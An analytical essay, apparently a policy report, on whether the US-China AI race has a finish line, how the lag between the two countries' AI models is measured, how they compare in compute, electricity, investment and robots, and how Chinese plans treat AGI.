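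This is a good argument against a prize that the winner can simply keep, but a poor one against long-lasting leads. Huang's remark that people will use AI forever has the same weakness. People will probably search the internet forever too, and Google has led that business for more than two decades. It has had to maintain and improve its search engine all that time, but its competitors still have not had an equal chance.

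At CSIS, Huang credited his company Nvidia's position partly to CUDA, its software for running programs on its chips. He said that he had been there "25 years first", time in which he had built up applications and relationships that a newcomer would have to reproduce. When Patel objected that selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese companies from making successful cars and phones, Huang answered, "We are not a car." He argued that computing systems are hard to replace because switching takes so much time and effort. He feared that Chinese developers would become similarly attached to Huawei, and said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a new DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first.

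Huang denies that one event will end the contest, but he thinks being early can bring an advantage lasting decades. For him, being early includes putting the technology to use. He told Hamre that "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution". His example was electricity, which he said was invented in Britain but which the Americans applied faster and more widely. This history is simplified, but it fits his argument because no single event gave the United States its lead in electricity.

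### Yann LeCun and the wrong road

When DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led many people to conclude that China was overtaking the United States, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told them, "You are reading this wrong." *Who's Ahead in the AI Race* (Sharma, 2025) explains that LeCun saw a success for open source, because developers anywhere can build on work that others have published. If he is right, counting national wins misses much of what happened. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, so his interpretation also reflected well on his employer.

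He later took the idea further in a 2026 speech, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He suggested that countries could jointly train one global AI system and share it, so that no single country would have won.

LeCun's technical objection is to the direction of the race. He has publicly rejected the belief that enlarging today's language models will produce AGI. He told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old child has seen as much data as the largest of these models, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He works instead on "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. On his view, a laboratory with the best language model might be winning a race in the wrong direction. His objection doesn't rule out a right direction, and the report's headline has him arguing that Europe can win "the next race".

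LeCun's business depends on this view. He left Meta after 12 years and founded AMI Labs, a start-up that The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* describes as a bet against the leading laboratories' whole approach. Recent results, including the FrontierMath scores, cast doubt on the idea that language models have stopped improving. He could still be right that such models will never run a power station or a factory well, but another kind of AI might still give its first builder a decisive lead.

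### Practitioners who think the race must be won

Others who build AI believe that the United States has to win. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a newspaper advertisement headlined "America Must Win the AI War". The headline doesn't explain what would end that war. Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, was then running Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI laboratories and worked for the US military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a wider industry effort, in which sincere believers mixed with companies that wanted government contracts or looser regulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. The advertisement was well placed to influence a new administration, and Scale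 AI stood to benefit if the government treated AI as a war.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also thinks that one side has to prevail, but he doubts that AGI, the milestone most often proposed as the finish line, is a useful term. In The Washington Post in July 2024, he asked whether democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI and wrote that there was "no third option". In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it in so many ways. OpenAI needs a great deal of capital, electricity and government goodwill to build its data centres, and all of these are easier to get if Americans believe their country must not lose.

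Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the most developed case that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, through AI that speeds up AI research. The limits he wants on chip sales to China would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors, so his interest conflicts with Huang's. Amodei has compared these sales to boasting that an American company made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles. When Patel repeated this, Huang called such comparisons "lunacy".

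Patel was deliberately arguing the other side, and he made a more concrete case for a lead than most executives do. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Patel attributed the American head start on repairing them to compute. American laboratories have more compute, so they can reach such abilities first. Compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once, and a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. By this reasoning, every additional chip helps China somewhat, and the "few critical years" before its factories catch up are the worst time to sell it more.

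Huang asked, "What is the critical year you're talking about?" He said that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Mythos and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has plentiful electricity. If the coming years were critical, he said, that was a reason to make sure the world's models were built on American technology. When Patel asked how this would prevent a cyberattack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way."

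Huang's case was weakest here. He accused Patel of claiming that any compute for China would mean losing everything, but Patel had claimed only that more compute helps. Huang also conceded that it would be bad for Chinese laboratories to reach the next Mythos first, which implies that the order of arrival matters, at least for a while. Yet in July he told Axios that Anthropic should make Mythos available to everyone, arguing that open models were available anyway. Doing so would have given up much of the head start Patel was describing.

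But Patel's argument does not depend on there being a finish line either. A government that accepts the argument has a reason to restrict chip sales now, even if nobody will ever win.

### What researchers as a group think

Some prominent AI engineers reject the finish line, while others say that the race must be won. The best-known surveys of AI researchers have not covered the US-China contest. They included questions about the future events that people propose as finish lines, and the answers are mixed.

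In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the forecasts gave the same odds by 2116. The wording changed the date by 69 years, even though the two achievements sound nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Even experts do not seem to have a definite event in mind, which supports Ng.

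The same survey offers some support to the other side. Some of the researchers assessed the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of them thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The main mechanism behind a decisive lead is therefore not a fringe idea in the field, although researchers who accept it need not believe that one country will win, because progress could speed up everywhere at once.

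LeCun's doubts had more support. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. Only 475 people took part. Both surveys came before the models of 2026, so some respondents have probably changed their minds.

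## Who is ahead, and on which measure?

The United States has the most capable AI models, most of the world's AI chips and far more private investment. China generates more electricity, installs more industrial robots and publishes the strongest open-weight models. Most arguments about the race are about the models. Estimates of the American lead in models, made in the second half of 2026, range from a couple of weeks to nine months.

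### Measuring a lag

Analysts measure how far the follower is behind by taking its best model, finding when the leader first had one as good, and counting the days between the two models. They use past results because nobody can know in advance how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using a scale from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so a single measurement depends a good deal on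 its date.

Raschka compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, which is different from comparing China with the United States because both countries make both kinds. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice Kimi's lag. Some strong Chinese models are closed. Alibaba, for example, sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The two averages cover different models and different periods, so they are not evidence that China nearly halved its lag.

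The US government's estimate is longer. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). Dan Wang estimated in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, that American laboratories led by six to nine months. The shortest estimates followed the release of Kimi K3 in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who declared in the report's title that China had caught up.

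China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but the bigger problem is that a percentage means little without the scale behind it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4 (March 2023) has about 126 points and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) about 152, so GPT-4 is only 17 percent behind a model that came out almost three years later. The frontier has gained 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, so a gap of 3 percent of GPT-5.2's score, or about four and a half points, would be a lag of about four months.

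### Why the estimates differ

The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on, estimated a gap of eight months.

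CAISI's method comes from school examinations, with models in place of students and tasks in place of questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals 50 percent when ability matches difficulty and approaches 100 percent as ability rises further above it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solved a given task half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

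This gap was hardly visible on three mathematics competitions, where DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, because these tests were already saturated. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of the US government, so its results call for some caution, although it did reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

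The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One explanation is that developers train their models on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions turn up in text collected from the internet. But private tests may measure different abilities, so the difference alone does not prove that developers trained on the public questions.

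The lag also varies from field to field. Kimi K3 took first place in front-end coding when it came out. By the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' testing centres, found a much larger gap in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into full control of the program. The best American models succeeded with about 20 and Kimi K3 with none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests compared the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could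 get them to do. Barry found that open-weight models in general were six to seven months behind in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Old tests can also make a developer look closer to the frontier than it is. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning models three months earlier, so GPT-4o was no longer the frontier.

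All these estimates also leave out models that nobody outside a laboratory can use. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American laboratories hold a model for three months before release and Chinese laboratories for one, the true lag is two months longer than the public one, but it is shorter if Chinese laboratories wait longer than American ones. Outsiders don't know how long either side waits, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows that the wait can be deliberate.

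Price also changes the comparison, because many customers want the best model they can afford. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60 percent as much. CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks, which is fairer than comparing prices per word because some models use many more words to reach an answer. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

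### What a few months are worth

If the lag really is four months, the size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

The evaluation group METR measures capability by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At that doubling rate, a rival four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours (27 divided by about 2.2), and a rival seven months behind would manage about seven hours, roughly one working day (27 divided by about 3.9).

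The same lag can be small or large, depending on the task. All three models would probably suit a company that wants help with tasks of an hour or two, but for a laboratory that wants to hand over a three-day research project, the difference could determine whether the work gets done.

The ratio in task length that a given lag implies depends on the doubling time. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones and gave the ratio as 1.74, which implies that closed models were doubling every 5.5 months. With METR's newer figure of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. In early 2025, when METR still put the doubling time at about seven months, a four-month lag meant a ratio of only 1.5, so a follower that has stayed four months behind since then has fallen further behind in the length of tasks its models can do.

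The gap in hours also widens if the doubling continues. After another year, the leader would be at about 270 hours and the follower at about 125. Progress on Epoch AI's index has followed a straight line, so a constant lag stays a constant number of points. There is no single correct scale. Task length is closer to what an employer pays for, but METR's hardest tasks are mostly software with checkable answers, and a lead on them may not carry over to work such as running a hospital.

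### Chips and electricity

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Wang gives the same ratio, about seven to one.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to estimate how many chips Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, could hold. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat these could remove. They estimated that the site could hold the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States, has about 14 times as much computing power.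 Huawei's main AI chip is about three quarters as powerful as the H100, a 2022 design, while Nvidia's newer chips are two and a half times as powerful as the H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. Multiplying the gaps in chip performance and production, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

Counting chips by country understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that was before Washington moved in November to restrict such rentals.

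China, however, is ahead in electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the whole European Union has installed (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*). New transmission lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build, so American companies may have chips before they have the power to run them.

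But a country also needs chips to run AI. If Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia ran its computers at full power all year, they would use about 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.02 percent of what China generates. China could power hundreds of such sites if it had the chips to fill them. Its electricity helps mainly by letting it run more of its weaker chips, as Huang described.

### Money, people and products

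The widest American lead is in private investment. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put it at $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, or about 23 to 1. The ratio for total investment is smaller, because the Chinese state also puts a lot of money into AI through public funds, which this measure leaves out. American laboratories also earn far more from customers. Wang argues that this revenue and better access to compute draw talented researchers from China to the United States.

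An older count by the think tank MacroPolo shows how much the American lead depends on researchers educated in China. Among the strongest authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. Yet 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. China therefore leads in talent if one counts where people studied, but not if one counts where they work, and those who left can move back.

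Chinese institutions publish more AI papers than American ones and receive more citations in total. But in the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, American institutions had more of the hundred most cited papers of each year from 2021 to 2023. Leading laboratories in both countries do not publish some of their best work, so papers have become a less reliable guide to what each side knows.

China has taken over the position Meta used to hold in open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important releases, and nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese. The only American one is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloads were closer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers had just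 under 16 percent. Downloads are a poor measure of actual use, because one company may download a model a thousand times for automated testing while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

Adoption by companies is even harder to compare, because national surveys use different questions. In 2022 IBM asked companies in both countries the same question, and 58 percent of Chinese respondents said their company was already using AI, compared with 25 percent of American respondents. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to adoption in 2026.

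China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are mechanical arms that repeat programmed movements, so the figures reflect the size of Chinese manufacturing more than the quality of Chinese AI. But with so many robots in place, China could quickly use better AI to control them.

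Self-driving taxis are a more direct test of AI in the physical world, and the two countries were close. The American company Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. China's Baidu reported the same weekly number of driverless rides at the end of October, about six months later. Rides also depend on permits, fares and fleet size, so this gap doesn't show how far Baidu's software was behind, if at all.

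### How the weights decide the leader

Four of the measures above show how much an overall ranking depends on the weight given to each. If the two countries split 100 points on each measure in proportion to their figures, the United States gets 68 for capability (assuming a four-month lag and METR's doubling time), 88 for compute, 29 for electricity and 10 for new industrial robots, and China gets the rest.

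| What the weights favour | Capability | Compute | Electricity | Robots | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 49 | **51** |
| The AI frontier | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | **66** | 34 |
| Industry | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 31 | **69** |

The facts are the same in all three rows. Equal weighting reflects a strong opinion, even though it looks neutral, because it makes a robot arm in a car factory count as much as the ability to build a frontier model. Its result is also fragile, since a different estimate of the lag can reverse the overall ranking. If the lag is seven months instead of four, the American capability score rises from 68 to 79, and the United States leads the first row by 51.5 to 48.5.

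### The case for counting compute more

A good objection to this exercise is that the measures are not independent. Patel's point about hacking, that more compute means better models and more copies of them, applies equally to research, software and robots. If compute drives the other measures, it should count for more than they do, and the United States is clearly ahead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes this argument with a slightly higher estimate of the American advantage in compute, nine to one. He thinks this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, and that it will matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, extra chips amount to extra researchers and experiments, as well as extra workers for the economy and, if needed, the army. A country with nine times the compute could run nine times as many copies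 of a model as its rival, even if the rival had stolen that model.

The record so far gives this argument mixed support. If more compute reliably produced much better models, an advantage of seven or nine to one should have produced a lead of more than a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used roughly 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Kimi scored about two points lower on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. The estimate for Grok is speculative, and Moonshot had four more months and could learn from other people's discoveries. But even if the ratio were only 20 to one, it would be hard to infer a laboratory's rank from its compute.

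That case is about training one model, but Parrack's argument is mostly about running many. Running many models is tied much more closely to compute, because a chip busy with one task can't do another.

He also considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States cannot, because American compute belongs to several competing companies. If the United States had nine times China's compute and five companies held equal shares of it, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a fully pooled China. Pooling would be difficult for China too, since its chips differ in type and are spread across many companies and sites.

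The same reasoning applies to electricity, since chips need it to run. Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its power stations. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, because export controls keep it from getting the equipment it needs most. These predictions could both be right, since Musk's has no date. The scarcest input deserves the most weight, and at the end of 2026 that is chips in China and, increasingly, electricity in the United States.

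## Is China pursuing the same goal?

Ranking two countries only makes sense if they are trying to do well at the same things. Many analysts of Chinese policy think the United States and China are not, and so are not in a race. They think American companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, while the Chinese government wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices. China's official plans mostly support this description of the government, but it fits China's leading AI companies much less well.

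### A race with one runner

In a June 2025 paper called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, rejected the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke gave their reasons in The Wire China: most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near, the leadership had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a giant state project to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke did see a race to AGI among American companies, which cited China when they wanted more electricity or less regulation.

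Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is trying to reach a finish line first, but he does not rule out that one exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls it plausible that the leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, makes a different objection in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, arguing that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. He could be right even if Beijing wanted AGI as badly as Silicon Valley does.

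China's intentions don't determine whether the AI race has a finish line. If superintelligence gave its first builder a decisive advantage, an American laboratory that built it first would gain that advantage even if China had never been competing. China's intentions matter more to how much the United States would risk by slowing down.

### What the plans promise

In August 2025, a month after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its own guidelines, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). They do not mention AGI or the United States. The State Council wants to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants take-up of AI agents and "smart terminals", which include phones, cars, robots and household devices, to exceed 70 percent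 by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It did not explain how officials should measure take-up, so how hard the targets are to meet depends largely on whether a phone with a chatbot counts. As with other adoption goals, another country reaching these targets first would not stop China from reaching them.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, contains more about both AGI and rivalry. In DigiChina's online forum of specialists, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economic think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage work on agents, robots and other branches of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *China declares AGI development to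 be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the mention of general AI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The writer Johanna Costigan noted in the DigiChina forum that the government left AGI out of its 2026 work report, which covers a single year. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but doesn't want to stake the country's future on it.

Costigan also wrote that this half-sentence is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but she seems to have missed a line in its list of goals for neuroscience. There, next to treatments for brain diseases, the planners promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It would be odd to list the project there if they expected it to decide the balance of world power, though "build" is a stronger commitment than "explore".

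China's plans show that Beijing wants to lead in AI. The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, or perhaps only "a main centre", since Chinese has no articles. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the State Council also wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" through that plan. In the 2026 plan, the government wants to secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Chorzempa was struck by how much the 2026 plan resembles the American one, since both governments promise to accelerate AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition. China is certainly competing, but it has not publicly named AGI as its goal.

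### A Chinese term with two meanings

Even the half-sentence about "general AI" is ambiguous. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", according to a translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese writers who use it usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human cognition. The planners may therefore want to explore the way to a machine as capable as a person, or they may only want better versions of the models that Chinese companies already sell.

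Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, leans towards reading the term as "general-purpose". Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, traces it to the official summary of a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The party newspaper, People's Daily, then explained the term by contrasting it with "specialised" AI, which can do only particular tasks. Local governments use it almost interchangeably with "AI".

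The People's Daily passage that Chan quotes also supports the opposing view. The newspaper equated the term with "strong AI" and described a system that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. The term alone therefore can't establish what Beijing wants. Analysts also disagree about when the term first mattered. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but Chan found the same Chinese term in the 2017 plan, in a passing reference to mathematical theories.

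### Efficiency, adoption and machines

Chinese companies are competing with each other, even if they are not all racing to AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan says they compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. A technique called mixture of experts divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which avoids most of the calculation. Another, quantisation, stores the model's numbers less precisely. If each number takes up eight binary digits instead of 16, the model needs half the memory and may lose little ability. Moonshot uses four digits and builds this format into training. American laboratories know these techniques too, but Chinese ones have had more reason to develop them.

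Most of the leading Chinese developers give their models away to win users, and hope to earn money from cloud services and support. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, has said that his company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China also leads in industrial robots, and its companies are putting AI into other devices. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that operates apps as a person would, for example to order food, though such phones have had trouble getting access to big apps such as WeChat.

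Chan later described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), meaning that they are convinced AI will transform the economy but don't expect one moment that changes everything. He compared their approach to the 2015 "Internet+" plan, which promoted the internet across the economy, and pointed out that nobody "won" the internet.

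R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agreed on the same podcast that "race" is too simple a word. But he thought racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where in his view politicians mostly use the word to justify policies after the fact. Chan and Edelman can both be right, because a government can be determined to overtake a rival without having a particular finish line in mind.

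### General intelligence with a body

Some of China's best-known AI scientists want to build general intelligence but doubt that language models are the way to get it. Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He compares today's language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard. He wants to build something more like a crow that has worked out how to use passing cars to crack nuts. Such a system would need few examples, have purposes of its own and understand its surroundings. His institute has built a simulated child that learns by acting in a virtual home.

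Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, told a robotics conference in Beijing in 2023 that the next challenge was general AI with a body. A robot that misjudges the weight of a cup can discover the error as soon as it lifts the cup, whereas a model trained only on text may never discover it. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* collects similar doubts about such models from other Chinese scientists. Hannas, Chang and Chou write in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring general AI with a body, and with values that the Communist Party has defined in advance.

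This weakens one of the usual arguments that China is pursuing a different goal. If Zhu and Yao are right, China's robots are a way to reach AGI rather than a practical alternative to it, and the country's many factories give it a good starting position. In 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, Zhu proposed giving general AI the priority that China once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

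In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson argues that the party has already chosen to make AGI a top-priority project in its technology planning, citing the support that Zhu's institute receives from the city of Beijing and the science ministry. But a state that funds many kinds of AI research can support one such institute without making AGI its priority. American Affairs argues more convincingly that the central government has not settled on a single approach and is letting several develop. It adds that there are new reasons to think party officials take superintelligence seriously.

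### Companies that do want AGI

The founders of several leading Chinese laboratories are much less cautious than the planners. "Our destination is AGI," DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, using the English letters, which avoids the problem of translation. Zhang Peng of Zhipu said his company was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin said he chose the name Moonshot because reaching AGI was his moonshot. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in autumn 2025, in terms an American executive could have used. He described AGI as only the beginning, to be followed by a superintelligence that improves itself.

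The technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin heard a more modest goal described at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But many American engineers mean roughly the same thing by AGI, so the two sides may be closer than he suggests.

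They differ more over what happens to whoever comes second. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a meeting at Tsinghua in early 2026 that once someone shows that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Someone who believes this can aim at AGI without thinking that the first to build it wins, though anyone who expects to come second also has a motive to believe it.

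The Chinese government could be racing in secret. Chan doubts it, because a government hiding such a race would probably stop founders from talking about AGI in public. He also says that if it were racing, it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, take over companies' data centres to pool their compute, and push developers to keep their best models secret. In February 2026 he saw it doing none of these things.

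Some of the evidence has shifted since then. DeepSeek, whose founder says he is aiming for AGI, is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to monitor and schedule computing power nationwide and to study building very large clusters, though this falls far short of seizing data centres. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export limits on China's most advanced models. But laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. AsiaOne reported that the draft export controls the commerce ministry proposed in October exempt technology already made public through open-source releases. Beijing may be considering limits simply to keep valuable technology from a rival, as Washington does with chips.

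The armed forces are harder to assess. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems. The army's newspaper has also run an essay on how AGI would change war, which shows that military writers are thinking about the possibility but not that the army is funding it. The introduction to the essay's English translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, notes that Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted having no insight into China's defence sector. Any large secret project to build AGI would need many advanced chips, which China is short of.

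### What changed in 2026

Chinese leaders spoke about AI with growing urgency during 2026, but said little more about AGI than before. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models, as Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Another contributor to that forum read the same summary as "game on for AI supremacy".

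In January 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making" transformation and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach, according to TechRadar's *Epoch-making technological transformation of AI can change the human race* (2026). The Five-Year Plan followed in March and promised "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies. The researcher Meicen Sun sensed new confidence in the plan. She said in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers had still been worried about falling too far behind the United States. But Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both readings are understandable, because the plan mentions AI constantly but mostly in connection with ordinary industries and services.

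By July, Xi was stressing cooperation to a foreign audience. In Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he recommends openness, open-source models and sharing.

### Choice or shortage of chips?

China may say that applications matter more because it can't get enough chips to compete on the largest models. Chan thinks that both this constraint and policy play a role. The evidence suggests that policy explains more of the government's emphasis on applications, while the chip shortage explains more of the companies' emphasis.

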